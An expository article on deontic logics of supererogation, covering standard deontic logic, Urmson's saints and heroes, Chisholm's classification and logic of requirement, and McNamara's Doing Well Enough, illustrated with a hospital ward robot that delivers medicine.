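# Deontic logics with supererogation, and their use in machine ethics

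## Obligation, permission and acts beyond duty

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It studies what follows from claims such as "you must return the car by noon" or "you may park here". The subject grew out of a comparison between duty and necessity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces to Islamic thought of the tenth century and to European thought before the fourteenth. The symbolic version dates mainly from 1951, when the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published the work that made deontic logic a field of its own.

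The standard system classes every act as required, forbidden, or neither, but everyday moral judgement makes finer distinctions. People admire a passer-by who runs into a burning house to save a neighbour's child, but they do not think she had to do it. Philosophers call such an act supererogatory, from a Latin verb for paying out more than is due. Some also recognise an opposite, the suberogatory act, which is bad to do but not forbidden. The standard system cannot express either notion. In *Logics for Supererogation and Allied Normative Concepts*, McNamara (2021) surveys attempts to formalise such notions and judges that only a small body of work, from the late 1980s onwards, meets the field's minimal formal standards.

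### The ward robot

Suppose a hospital's ward robot has to bring a patient's medicine during the night. There are four possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best.

| Level | What the robot does | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It does not deliver the medicine | No |
| 1 | It delivers the medicine and ignores the patient's greeting | Yes |
| 2 | It delivers the medicine and answers the greeting | Yes |
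| 3 | It delivers, answers, and stays all night with the frightened patient, wearing out its battery | Yes |

At each level the robot can take the left or the right corridor, which makes eight outcomes. The choice of corridor is morally irrelevant. To limit the cases to these eight, we assume that at level 0 the robot neither answers the patient nor stays.

Let *d* stand for "the robot delivers the medicine", *g* for "it answers the greeting", *s* for "it stays all night" and *l* for "it takes the left corridor". The sign ¬ means "not".

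### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) has one basic operator, OB, which attaches to a sentence. If *d* is "the robot delivers the medicine", then OB *d* means "it is obligatory that the robot delivers the medicine". SDL interprets OB using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. A model of SDL contains a set of worlds, a record of which sentences are true in each, and a relation that links each world to the worlds that are acceptable relative to it. A world is acceptable if it contains no breach of the obligations in force. The only condition on the relation is seriality, which means that every world must have at least one acceptable world.

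For the ward robot, the worlds are the eight outcomes. The six at levels 1, 2 and 3 are acceptable whichever outcome occurs.

OB *p* is true when *p* is true in every acceptable world. The other notions follow by definition:

- Permissible: PE *p* means ¬OB ¬*p*. At least one acceptable world makes *p* true.
- Prohibited: IM *p* means OB ¬*p*. No acceptable world makes *p* true.
- Optional: OP *p* means ¬OB *p* & ¬OB ¬*p*. Some acceptable worlds make *p* true and others make it false.

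OB *d* is true because the robot delivers the medicine in all six acceptable outcomes. It remains true even if the robot fails to deliver. At level 0, *d* is false, but the acceptable outcomes are the same, so the robot still has the duty and has violated it. Unlike a necessary proposition, an obligatory one can be false.

The usual axioms of SDL are the tautologies of propositional logic and two principles about obligation. Its rules of inference are modus ponens (from *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q*) and one rule for OB.

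- K: OB(*p* → *q*) → (OB *p* → OB *q*).
- D: OB *p* → ¬OB ¬*p*.
- Necessitation: if *p* is a theorem, so is OB *p*.

K holds in every model because if *p* → *q* and *p* are both true in all the acceptable worlds, *q* must be true in all of them too. D, the principle that obligations never conflict, depends on seriality, which guarantees at least one acceptable world. If OB *p* and OB ¬*p* were both true, *p* and ¬*p* would both be true in that world, which is impossible. Without seriality there might be no acceptable world, and then everything would be obligatory, including both *p* and ¬*p*.

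Oddly, necessitation makes it obligatory that the robot either takes the left corridor or does not. Few people would defend this as a claim about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rule as a convenience that places SDL among the well-studied modal logics. Together with K, the rule also makes the logical consequences of an obligation obligatory. If *p* → *q* is a theorem, necessitation gives OB(*p* → *q*), and K then gives OB *p* → OB *q*. So if the robot has a duty to deliver the medicine, it also has a "duty" to deliver it or stay all night, which it fulfills by delivering it.

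D is more contentious. People make incompatible promises, and then seem to have conflicting obligations. McNamara agrees that such conflicts occur and deals with them by reading OB as "it is overridingly obligatory that", so that OB covers only duties that override whatever competes with them. On that reading, D is true by virtue of its meaning. Most of the literature on supererogation likewise assumes a notion of duty that allows no conflicts.

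### Three classes, and what falls into the middle one

SDL implies that everything is obligatory, optional or prohibited, and never more than one of these. McNamara calls this the Traditional Threefold Classification. It looks like a substantial claim about morality, but very little goes into it. Written out in terms of OB, the claim that the three classes cover everything is

OB *p* ∨ (¬OB *p* & ¬OB ¬*p*) ∨ OB ¬*p*.

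The claim that everything is obligatory, optional or prohibited is a tautology, true whatever OB means. The definition of "optional" already excludes the obligatory and the prohibited, so the claim that the three classes do not overlap adds only that nothing is both obligatory and prohibited, which is D. Anyone who accepts the definitions and denies that overriding duties conflict must therefore accept the whole classification.

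Applied to the ward robot, it gives these results:

| Sentence | True in how many of the six acceptable outcomes | Status in SDL | Everyday verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers the medicine (*d*) | 6 | Obligatory | Required |
| It does not deliver the medicine (¬*d*) | 0 | Prohibited | Wrong |
| It answers the greeting (*g*) | 4 | Optional | Decent |
| It delivers and ignores the greeting (*d* & ¬*g*) | 2 | Optional | Petty |
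| It stays all night (*s*) | 2 | Optional | Heroic |
| It takes the left corridor (*l*) | 3 | Optional | Trivial |

The first two rows are as they should be. The trouble lies in the other four, where a heroic act, a petty one and a choice of corridor all receive the same status. (The numbers themselves carry no weight. For "optional", all that matters is that the count is neither six nor zero.)

### Urmson's saints and heroes

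In his 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes", the British philosopher J. O. Urmson objected to dividing all acts into duties, wrongs, and acts that are permitted and morally indifferent. His best-known example of an act that fits none of these categories is a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Another is a doctor going to a city struck by plague.

Pybus (1982), in *Saints and Heroes*, a reply to Urmson's paper of the same title, summarises the argument. These acts are not duties, because nobody could tell the other soldiers that they should have done the same, or reproach doctors who stayed away from the plague. They are plainly not wrong, but calling them permissible is not enough, since whoever does them deserves moral praise. So a classification of acts needs a fourth class. Ryding (1985), in *Moraliskt överkvalificerade handlingar* ("morally overqualified acts"), focuses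 on the soldier who does not jump, whom we would not have blamed for taking cover and saving his own life. Ryding adds that this holds at least within our own culture.

Level 3 follows the same pattern. Nobody could complain about a robot that delivered the medicine, answered the patient and went on to the next room, but a robot that stays with the patient does something better, to its own disadvantage.

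Some philosophers, including Pybus, do not accept the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) sets out the main objection. If an act is good, there is reason to do it, and if it is the best act available, the reasons are conclusive, so a person who does something else has failed in a duty. A milder opponent can say that the soldier who takes cover has a duty but also an excuse, which would explain equally well why nobody reproaches him. The usual defence is that "ought" can express either a recommendation or a duty. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, while "you ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may well state a duty. An act's goodness supports recommending it, but a further argument is needed to show that a particular person has a duty to do it.

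Whether any acts are good beyond duty is a dispute in ethics, and it would be strange for a logic to decide it. If "good beyond duty" were a contradiction, people who believe in such acts would be making a logical mistake, and they do not seem to be. Even someone who doubts that such acts exist therefore has enough reason to want a logic in which the notion is at least consistent.

### Beyond duty and below decency

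Informally, an act is supererogatory if it is good or praiseworthy to do but not required. An exact definition is harder to give. "Good to do but not bad not to do" is open to the objection that leaving a heroic act undone can have very bad results, such as the deaths of several soldiers. "Praiseworthy to do but not blameworthy not to do" comes closer, but we mainly praise the person rather than the act. We praise people for doing a plain duty that frightened them, and we often do not praise a favour that took no effort.

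The word "supererogatory" has a wide and a narrow use. The wide use includes small favours and acts of politeness, so answering the patient's greeting may count. The narrow use covers only saintly or heroic acts, so only the night at the bedside qualifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the narrow use for ethics because it picks out acts with a distinct moral merit, but logicians have mostly accepted a wider one.

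Suberogatory acts, the supposed mirror image of supererogatory ones, are bad or blameworthy to do but not prohibited. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm brought the idea into English-language philosophy in 1963 under the name "offence". He argued that a scheme with a place for good acts that are not obligatory should also have one for bad acts that are not forbidden.

It is much less clear whether any act is bad but permitted. A standard example is the diner who lingers at a restaurant table while other people wait, which is inconsiderate but trivial. Ingratitude is a more serious candidate, though a long tradition counts gratitude as a duty, which would make ingratitude wrong. Nobody has given a convincing example of an act that is villainous and still permitted, which would be the true counterpart to the hero's act. A plausible reason is that goodness has no upper limit, so a morality cannot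 demand the extreme of it, whereas extreme badness is the first thing that any morality forbids.

The ward robot's rudeness at level 1 is of the same kind as the rudeness in the restaurant case. A reader who doubts that suberogatory acts exist can still accept the example by treating level 1 as the least good of the acceptable outcomes, with nothing bad in it.

### Optional is not the same as indifferent

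Much of the dispute between defenders of supererogation and deontic logicians comes from confusing "indifferent" with "optional". McNamara observes that at some times of year it makes no difference, moral or otherwise, whether he wears socks around the house. IN *p* means "it makes no moral difference whether *p*". Two principles seem safe. If *p* is indifferent, then so is ¬*p*, because the question is whether *p* or not. And whatever is indifferent is optional (IN *p* → OP *p*).

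But not every optional act is indifferent. In McNamara's example, a mailwoman goes into a burning building for an infant, reaches the top floor and, badly burned and close to passing out, lowers the child from a window to a neighbour. Her rescue and the colour of her socks that day were both optional, but only the colour of her socks was indifferent. For the ward robot, *l* and *s* are both optional, but the choice of corridor makes no moral difference, while spending the night at the bedside does.

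Deontic logicians have blurred this from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* record that "I", for "indifferent", is a routine symbol for the condition of being neither obligatory nor prohibited. McNamara finds the same slip in von Wright's paper of 1951 and, ironically, in Urmson's own essay. The slip matters because it puts a very different threefold classification in the place of the harmless one:

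OB *p* ∨ IN *p* ∨ IM *p*.

This states that everything is obligatory, forbidden or morally indifferent, which excludes cases like the mailwoman's. It is not a tautology. Given the SDL definitions and the two principles about IN, it holds only if OP *p* and IN *p* are equivalent, which McNamara calls Moral Rigor.

Defenders of supererogation since Urmson have used the slogan "the threefold scheme must go." The slogan is right about the classification with "indifferent" in the middle, but it does not apply to SDL, which has no operator for indifference and so cannot express the claim that the optional is indifferent. One can add an operator IN to SDL, with IN *p* → OP *p* as an axiom but not its converse, and keep every theorem that SDL had before. This subdivides the optional without changing its boundaries. McNamara draws from this a test for any richer system, which he calls Urmson's constraint.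 It requires that IN *p* → OP *p* be a logical truth and that OP *p* → IN *p* not be one.

An operator for indifference is not enough to define supererogation, because an act can be optional and not indifferent without being supererogatory. In the ward robot example, staying all night (*s*) is optional and not indifferent. But if *s* is optional then so is ¬*s*, and if *s* is not indifferent then neither is ¬*s*. If everything optional and not indifferent were supererogatory, then *not* staying all night would be supererogatory too. That is absurd, since the robot can avoid staying by doing the bare minimum, or by leaving the medicine undelivered. McNamara's provisional scheme therefore has five classes: the obligatory, the prohibited, the indifferent, the supererogatory, and a remainder of optional things, such as not staying, that make a moral difference without being supererogatory.

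### What SDL cannot say about the robot

To distinguish between acts in the middle class, a logic must rank some acceptable outcomes above others, and an SDL model contains no such ranking. Someone with perverse values could agree that levels 1, 2 and 3 are all acceptable but think level 1 the best and level 3 the worst. This person's SDL model of the ward would be identical to the original, because a model specifies only which worlds are acceptable and which sentences are true in them. Every SDL formula would therefore have the same truth value in both, so no SDL formula can mean that staying all night is better than duty requires.

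The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a semantics that orders worlds by goodness and counts OB *p* as true when *p* is true in all the best ones. It yields exactly the same logic, but if only the best worlds are acceptable, no act can go beyond duty. In the ward robot example, only the two outcomes at level 3 are best, so it becomes obligatory to answer the greeting and to stay all night. A robot that delivers the medicine and answers politely has then done something prohibited, though the corridor is still optional. McNamara therefore avoids the common phrase "ideal worlds" and speaks of acceptable ones. SDL is neutral about where the line of acceptability falls, but it can draw only one line and treats all the worlds above it alike.

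Ordinary advice shows the same limitation. It is sensible to say "The robot may ignore the greeting, but it ought to answer". If OB stands for "ought", this becomes PE ¬*g* & OB *g*, which is a contradiction because PE ¬*g* is equivalent to ¬OB *g* by the definition of permission. The natural explanation is that "may" is the dual of "must", that OB means "must", and that "ought" is something weaker for which SDL has no symbol. SDL also has no symbol for "the least the robot could do" in "the least the robot could do is deliver the medicine", which refers to a minimum among the acceptable outcomes. McNamara's system, Doing Well Enough, ranks those outcomes and adds operators for the minimum and the maximum. Chisholm's earlier proposal classified each act by whether doing it would be good, bad or neither, and whether not doing it would be good, bad or neither, rather than starting from duty.

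## Chisholm's classification by the value of doing and not doing

Chisholm set out his classification in "Supererogation and Offence" (1963, reprinted in 1982). Obligation is one of its classes rather than its starting point. The idea came out of his criticism of a scheme that the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong published in 1894.

### Meinong's five classes

Meinong divided acts into the meritorious, the required, the indifferent, the excusable and the reprehensible. Chisholm equated the meritorious with the supererogatory and the excusable with what he called offences. On this scheme, supererogatory and obligatory acts are good, while offences and forbidden acts are bad. Juruś (1994) compares the two philosophers in *Pojęcia wartościujące i deontyczne u A. Meinonga i R. Chisholma* and notes that Meinong was reluctant to use a word as strong as "bad" for the excusable.

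Meinong also ranked the classes, holding that any supererogatory act is better than any obligatory one, any obligatory act better than any offence, and any offence better than any forbidden act. Chisholm rejected the whole ranking. He pointed out that lending someone a book is supererogatory but hardly better than saving a life when one has a duty to save it. Juruś accepts that example but notes that Chisholm gave none against the claim that obligatory acts are better than offences. It is hard to see what one could be, since obligatory acts are good and offences are bad. Chisholm dropped this part of the criticism in his later work.

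The more important disagreement was over what Meinong called the law of omission. Both agreed that omitting an obligatory act is forbidden and that omitting a forbidden act is obligatory. Meinong also held that omitting a supererogatory act is an offence and that omitting an offence is supererogatory. In his example, profiting at a business competitor's expense is excusable, and stepping aside so that the competitor can profit is meritorious. Chisholm replied that merely refusing to win by something close to cheating is no great deed, and that merely not stepping aside is no offence. If Meinong were right, a ward robot that delivered the medicine, answered the patient and moved on would commit an offence by not staying all night.

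### The nine classes

Chisholm kept one idea from the law of omission, that the status of an act depends on both the value of doing it and the value of not doing it. Doing and not doing can each have one of three values, which gives nine classes.

| Doing it | Not doing it | Chisholm's name | Example | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Totally supererogatory | Perhaps visiting one lonely relative when the only alternative is visiting another | None |
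| Good | Neither | Supererogatory commission | Doing a small favour | Staying all night |
| Good | Bad | Obligatory | Returning a borrowed pen | Delivering the medicine |
| Neither | Good | Supererogatory omission | Taking a profit that one could leave to a competitor | Not staying all night |
| Neither | Neither | Indifferent | Wearing socks around the house | Taking the left corridor |
| Neither | Bad | Offence of omission | Thanking someone for a gift | Answering the greeting |
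| Bad | Good | Impermissible | Keeping the borrowed pen | Not delivering the medicine |
| Bad | Neither | Offence of commission | Informing on a competitor out of malice, where this is permitted | Ignoring the greeting |
| Bad | Bad | Totally offensive | Perhaps keeping a promise to one friend by betraying another | None |

The names of the two "omission" classes describe not doing the act, rather than the act itself. Taking the profit belongs to the class called "supererogatory omission" because *not* taking it would be supererogatory. Thanking someone belongs to the other class because failing to thank them is an offence.

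The malicious informer is Chisholm's own, controversial example of an offence that is villainous rather than trivial. The example of thanks fits Horgan and Timmons's view, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that gratitude is morally "expected" but not a duty. Showing it therefore earns no praise, but failing to show it earns blame.

The table likewise treats answering the greeting as a courtesy that is neutral to perform and bad to omit. Someone who thinks answering is good and staying silent is not bad would classify answering as a supererogatory commission. The scheme allows either view because its user assigns the values.

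### Turning the scheme into a logic

Chisholm set out no axioms or models for this scheme. McNamara, in *Logics for Supererogation and Allied Normative Concepts*, supplies both. He replaces talk of acts with sentences about what one agent does, and adds two operators. GD *p* means that *p* would be a good thing to do, and BD *p* that it would be a bad thing to do. If neither holds, *p* is neutral, NU *p*. The main definitions are then:

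- Obligatory: OB *p* means GD *p* & BD ¬*p*.
- Impermissible: IM *p* means BD *p* & GD ¬*p*.
- Supererogatory: SU *p* means GD *p* & NU ¬*p*.
- Offence: OF *p* means BD *p* & NU ¬*p*.
- Indifferent: IN *p* means NU *p* & NU ¬*p*.

"Permissible" and "optional" keep their SDL definitions in terms of OB.

McNamara turns this classification into a logic by assuming, besides the tautologies and modus ponens, only that nothing is both good and bad, ¬(GD *p* & BD *p*), and that logically equivalent sentences have the same value. Each of *p* and ¬*p* is then exactly one of good, bad or neutral, so the pair falls into exactly one of the nine classes.

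The logic must also not have GD *p* → BD ¬*p* as a theorem. If it did, nothing could be good to do and neutral not to do, so supererogatory acts would be impossible. Juruś reports an independent argument that Chisholm later gave against this principle. Meinong's definition of intrinsic goodness implied that a state of affairs is good exactly when its negation is bad. Chisholm considered a world without any people ten feet tall. On Meinong's view, it would contain the good of no ten-foot person suffering and the evil of no ten-foot person being happy, and the same for people of eleven feet, twelve feet and so on. Every world would therefore contain infinite good and infinite evil.

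Most of the expected principles follow from the definitions. D holds, for example, because if OB *p* and OB ¬*p* were both true, *p* would be both good and bad. Whatever is supererogatory or an offence is optional but not indifferent, so the logic satisfies Urmson's constraint. SU *p* and SU ¬*p* cannot both be true. Meinong's disputed laws fail, as Chisholm wanted. If staying all night is supererogatory, not staying is neutral, so it isn't an offence, because an offence has to be bad.

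The resulting logic of obligation is much weaker than SDL. Chisholm did not discuss the value of compound acts, so almost nothing follows about them. One welcome result is that a duty to deliver the medicine no longer implies a "duty" to deliver it or stay all night. But duties to deliver the medicine and to alert the nurse also no longer imply a duty to do both, which is less welcome. One cannot even prove that contradictions are never obligatory, which McNamara finds odd in a logic that already rules out conflicting obligations. He suggests an extra axiom to exclude the only case in which a contradiction could be obligatory, where it is good and its negation, a tautology, is bad.

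In McNamara's models, each world has a list of good propositions and a list of bad propositions, and no proposition is on both. A proposition is a set of worlds. GD *p* is true at a world if the set of worlds where *p* holds is on that world's good list, and BD *p* is true if it is on the bad list. The ward has eight outcomes and therefore 256 such sets. To reproduce the ward column of the table, we put delivering and staying all night on the good list, and not delivering and ignoring the greeting on the bad list. The lists don't depend on the ranking of the outcomes, so we could also put "stays all night" on the bad list instead.

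### The classes that cause trouble

Later writers have not taken up the "totally supererogatory" and "totally offensive" classes. The names are odd, since a totally supererogatory act is not supererogatory by Chisholm's definition. Adding the axioms GD *p* → ¬GD ¬*p* and BD *p* → ¬BD ¬*p* removes both and leaves seven classes. Chisholm and Ernest Sosa arrived at the same seven in 1966, when they defined good and bad in terms of the relation "intrinsically preferable to".

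There is another reason to drop these classes besides the lack of examples. The definition of duty makes sense only if "good" means morally good all things considered, because something can be good in one respect and bad in another. McNamara asks why, if *p* and ¬*p* can both be good all things considered, *p* could not be both good and bad all things considered. The scheme collapses if that is possible, and Chisholm gave no independent reason to rule it out.

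A more serious difficulty is that the definition of supererogation includes some acts that only meet the minimum duty. Chisholm imagined someone who must give some surplus goods to one member of a group, but may choose which member. In McNamara's version, the required gift is $25, and the giver chooses Jones. Giving Jones the money is good. Not giving it to Jones is neither good, since the giver might then give to nobody, nor bad, since the giver might choose Smith instead. Giving Jones exactly the required $25 is therefore good to do and neutral not to do, so the definition counts it as supererogatory. Giving Jones $50 would go beyond duty, but the definition puts both gifts in the same class.

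The same thing happens on the ward. Delivering the medicine by the left corridor is good, since the patient gets the medicine. Not delivering it by the left corridor is neutral, since the robot might use the right corridor or not deliver at all. The definition therefore makes delivery by the left corridor supererogatory. A defender could avoid this result by calling only *delivering* good and delivering by the left corridor neutral, but then an act that completely fulfils a duty would be neither good nor bad, and Chisholm seems to have regarded the gift to Jones as good. The definition lacks a comparison with the least that duty allows.

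The definition of obligation is doubtful too. Suppose a stranger asks someone in a rush for complicated directions. Helping would be somewhat good and not helping somewhat bad, but McNamara thinks morality might still leave the choice open. Chisholm held that an act can be bad without being forbidden and good without being obligatory, so it is unclear why an act that is both good to do and bad not to do should be a duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Stocker criticised Chisholm in 1967 for failing to distinguish badness from wrongness. On the ward, many people would find it good for the robot to answer the greeting and bad for it to ignore the greeting. By Chisholm's definition they must call answering obligatory, even if they think the robot is free to stay silent.

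Juruś questions whether not killing someone is good or only neutral. If it is neutral, killing is bad to do and neutral not to do, which is the definition of an offence. Offences are permitted, so the classification would make the opposite mistake and permit a forbidden act. To avoid this result, Chisholm has to count every omission of a forbidden act as good.

### The logic of requirement

In "The Ethics of Requirement" (1964), Chisholm tried a different foundation. He claimed that a single ethical notion, "*p* requires *q*", and the concept of an act were enough to define all the fundamental concepts of ethics. Requirement is a relation between states of affairs. Making a promise requires keeping it, but the relation also occurs outside ethics, as in music, where a dominant seventh requires the tonic chord.

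The formula *p*R*q* means that *p* would require *q* if *p* were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* gives the example of a promise to meet someone for lunch. Once I have made the promise, I am actually required to turn up. If I meet an injured stranger on the way, and only I can treat them, this further fact overrides the requirement.

Chisholm added axioms in "Practical Reason and the Logic of Requirement" (1974). Leaving out one that McNamara shows to be redundant, and writing ◇ for "it is possible that", they are:

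- If *p*R*q*, then necessarily *p*R*q*.
- *p*R*q* → ◇(*p* & *q*).
- Some pairs of compatible states of affairs require contradictory things.
- (*p*R*q* & *p*R*r*) → *p*R(*q* & *r*).
- (*p*R*r* & *q*R*r*) → (*p* ∨ *q*)R*r*.
- (*p* ∨ *q*)R*r* → (*p*R*r* ∨ *q*R*r*).

It follows that no single state of affairs requires both *q* and ¬*q*. If it did, it would require *q* & ¬*q*, which is not compatible with anything. So when *p* requires *q* and *r* requires ¬*q*, the combination *p* & *r* cannot require both, and at least one of the requirements is overridden.

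This is possible because a requirement can stop holding when further facts are added. Suppose a doctor's order for the patient's medicine requires the robot to deliver it. If the patient has since developed an allergy, the order and the allergy together require the robot *not* to deliver it. If the pharmacy has then substituted a safe version, the three facts together require delivery again. Chisholm defines *r* as overriding *p*'s requiring *q* when *p* requires *q*, *p* & *r* does not require *q*, and *p*, *q* and *r* could all be true together.

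He could then define "it ought to be that *q*", written OU *q*, as meaning that some true *p* requires *q* and no truth *r* overrides that requirement. The definition needs the condition that *p*, *q* and *r* could all be true together, which McNamara and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both leave out of their formulas for "ought". Suppose the robot fails to deliver. The order and the failure together cannot require delivery, since nothing requires what is incompatible with it. Without the condition, the failure would therefore override the requirement, and nobody could ever fail to do what they ought. Restoring the condition solves this, but McNamara's proof of his theorem that oughts never conflict then fails when the facts that require *q* and the facts that require ¬*q* jointly rule out *q* or ¬*q*.

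### Supererogation without a personal duty

OU applies to states of affairs, whoever brings them about. To speak of what an agent ought to do, Chisholm added an operator for agency. BA *q* means "the agent brings it about that *q*", and the agent ought to bring *q* about when OU BA *q*. Bringing about *q* is supererogatory when

OU *q* & ¬OU BA *q* & ¬OU ¬BA *q*.

In words, *q* ought to be the case, but the agent has no duty to bring it about and no duty not to. The standard example is a dangerous mission for which somebody ought to volunteer, though no particular person has to. On the ward, perhaps the frightened patient ought to have company through the night, but the robot does not have to provide it. The condition that the agent has no duty not to act excludes meddling. Even if a neighbour's child ought to be disciplined, that does not make it supererogatory for a stranger to do it.

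In an offence, by contrast, ¬*q* ought to be the case, but the agent is free to bring *q* about or not. Under both definitions, an act can be optional without being indifferent. When Elizabeth Anscombe and Joseph Raz suggested in their comments on the 1974 paper that the theory left no room for supererogation, Chisholm answered by repeating the definition he had given ten years earlier.

McNamara counts it as a strength that something can be mandatory without being any particular person's duty, since groups often depend on someone stepping forward. But Chisholm gave no principles connecting requirement with agency, and some natural ones cause problems. If *p* requires that *q* not happen, it seems that *p* also requires the agent not to bring *q* about. Adding this as an axiom makes offences impossible, because the definition of an offence includes both OU ¬*q* and ¬OU ¬BA *q*, while the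 axiom derives OU ¬BA *q* from OU ¬*q*.

Omissions cause a different problem. Suppose you and I are left with one last piece of cake, and it ought to be that one of us has it, but it does not matter which. If I leave it for you, I seem to do something supererogatory. Yet it is not the case that I ought to go without, so Chisholm's definition does not apply. Worse, if I eat the cake, then one of us has it, which ought to be the case and which I had no duty to bring about, so eating it is supererogatory by his definition. Chisholm could say that leaving the cake is merely praiseworthy, but McNamara answers that whoever leaves it has given up more than they had to, whatever their motives.

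Another problem is that OU has to express both "ought" and "must", even though Chisholm described the supererogatory as what you ought to do but don't have to. If OU means "ought", it is too weak for duties such as feeding one's children, but if it means "must", anything that merely ought to be done can count as indifferent.

The theory also undoes much of the 1963 scheme. Chisholm now defined "*q* is good" as OU *q* and "*q* is bad" as OU ¬*q*, which makes *p* good exactly when ¬*p* is bad. The earlier scheme had to exclude this principle, because it makes the 1963 definitions of supererogation and offence contradictory. The new definitions also prevent two incompatible things from both being good, yet it might be good to spend the day helping one neighbour and equally good to spend it helping another. Likewise, on the ward, it is good for the robot to answer the patient and move on, and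 better for it to answer and stay all night. McNamara concludes that an account of action beyond duty needs permissible options of different rank, which is the structure he builds into Doing Well Enough.

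## McNamara's Doing Well Enough: operators and models

Doing Well Enough (DWE) keeps SDL's acceptable worlds and ranks them from least to most good. McNamara presented it in his 1996 paper *Doing Well Enough* as a minor variation on the framework of his 1990 dissertation. He wanted a logic that fits how people ordinarily talk about duty. They distinguish what someone must do from what they ought to do, and they also speak of the least someone can do. SDL has only the operator OB for all of these.

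### Must and ought

Twentieth-century moral philosophers and deontic logicians mostly used "must" and "ought" interchangeably. McNamara says in *Must I Do What I Ought?* that "must" is the stronger word: I ought to do whatever I must do, but I don't have to do everything I ought to do.

McNamara imagines two colleagues who drive to work together and can leave the highway at either of two exits. At the last moment the passenger remembers that a bridge on the second route is closed, so they have to take the first exit. The passenger says "You ought to turn here." This is true but misleading, because it suggests that the second exit is a slightly worse option rather than no option at all. A driver who carries on to the second exit can fairly ask why the passenger did not say "must".

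So "ought" normally suggests that an act is optional. If "ought" meant the same as "must", that suggestion would contradict its meaning. Sarcastic remarks do suggest the opposite of what they literally mean, as when someone says "that's just great" about a disaster, but the passenger is not being sarcastic.

Other uses of "must" and "ought" support the distinction. A deadline is the time by which someone must finish, and "ought to finish" would be too weak. An employer who says "you must do this" gives an order, while one who says "you ought to do this" gives advice. McNamara finds the same difference outside ethics. A card player who has kept track of the deck can say that the next card must be a spade or a club, and that it ought to be a spade but need not be. Legal rules use "must" and generally avoid "ought". McNamara suggests that this is because the law separates acceptable from unacceptable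 options without ranking the acceptable ones.

For logic, the most important evidence that "ought" differs from "must" concerns permission. "You can turn here" means that it is not the case that you must not turn here. The equivalence fails if "ought" replaces "must". If the bridge merely slowed the traffic, the driver could take the second exit even though she ought not to. SDL defines PE *p* as ¬OB ¬*p*, so its OB has to mean "must", and "ought" needs a separate operator.

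When "ought" seems to mean "must", as in "you ought to keep your promise", McNamara attributes the extra strength to the subject matter, since we already know that people have to keep their promises. He therefore sees no need to treat "ought" as ambiguous. Similarly, "It's either Tuesday or Thursday" rules out both because no day is both, so we need not give "or" a second, exclusive meaning. An opponent could resist this argument from economy, but DWE does not depend on it. As long as "ought" has at least one meaning weaker than "must", a logic needs some way to express that meaning.

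Treating the two words as equivalent also makes supererogation look impossible, because the truism "you ought to do the best you can" then makes the best available act a duty.

### The least one can do

In "the least you can do is call and say you won't be there", the word "can" has to mean "may", since anyone is *able* to do less than call. People also say "the least you could have done was call" to reproach someone for falling short of even the lowest acceptable option. The idiom therefore presupposes that the acceptable options are ranked and that one of them is lowest. McNamara reports that logicians and moral philosophers had paid the idiom virtually no attention.

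A definition of supererogation needs this notion of a minimum. Doing something in addition to what duty requires is not enough to go beyond duty, because nobody can fulfil a duty without doing so in some particular way, and the duty usually does not specify which way. The ward robot has to take one corridor or the other, so if any addition counted, every delivery would go beyond duty. McNamara remarks that this would make it too easy to be a hero.

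McNamara instead compares an act with the least good way of doing everything that duty requires. Suppose I have promised to contact you. I can write or visit but am too busy to do both, and a visit would be better. My duty is only to contact you in one of these ways, but doing the minimum requires writing. A visit goes beyond duty because I cannot visit while doing the minimum.

### Worlds in order

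A DWE frame consists of three things, (*W*, *A*, ≤):

- *W* is a non-empty set of worlds.
- *A* is the acceptability relation of SDL. *Aij* means that *j* is acceptable relative to *i*, and every world has at least one world that is acceptable relative to it.
- ≤ gives each world *i* an ordering of the worlds acceptable relative to it. *j* ≤ᵢ *k* means that, relative to *i*, *k* is at least as good as *j*.

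The ordering must be transitive, so if *j* ≤ᵢ *k* and *k* ≤ᵢ *m*, then *j* ≤ᵢ *m*. It must also be the case that *j* ≤ᵢ *k* or *k* ≤ᵢ *j* exactly when *j* and *k* are both acceptable relative to *i*. Any two acceptable worlds are therefore comparable, and unacceptable worlds are not in the ordering. (A weaker version of the system allows acceptable worlds that are not comparable.) Ties are possible, so the acceptable worlds fall into levels. We write *j* =ᵢ *k* when *j* and *k* are on the same level.

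Both *A* and ≤ are relative to a world because what is acceptable and what is better can depend on the circumstances. If another patient had a heart attack during the night, staying with the frightened patient might no longer be acceptable. In the ward example the circumstances are fixed, so all eight outcomes share one set of acceptable worlds and one ordering.

A model also specifies which sentences are true in which worlds. The notation *j* ⊨ *p* means that *p* is true at *j*. The truth conditions at a world *i* are as follows.

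| Operator | When it is true at *i* | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| OB *p* | *p* is true in every acceptable world | ∀*j*(*Aij* → *j* ⊨ *p*) |
| PE *p* | *p* is true in some acceptable world | ∃*j*(*Aij* & *j* ⊨ *p*) |
| MI *p* | From some acceptable world downward, *p* is always true | ∃*j*(*Aij* & ∀*k*(*k* ≤ᵢ *j* → *k* ⊨ *p*)) |
| MA *p* | From some acceptable world upward, *p* is always true | ∃*j*(*Aij* & ∀*k*(*j* ≤ᵢ *k* → *k* ⊨ *p*)) |
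| IN *p* | Every level of acceptable worlds has a world where *p* is true and one where it is false | ∀*j*[*Aij* → (∃*k*(*k* =ᵢ *j* & *k* ⊨ *p*) & ∃*k*(*k* =ᵢ *j* & *k* ⊨ ¬*p*))] |

OB and PE work as in SDL and don't depend on the ordering. OB expresses "must", MA expresses "ought", and MI *p* means that the least one can do involves *p*. IN *p* is true when every acceptable level of goodness is available both with *p* and without it, so there is no point in deliberating about whether *p*.

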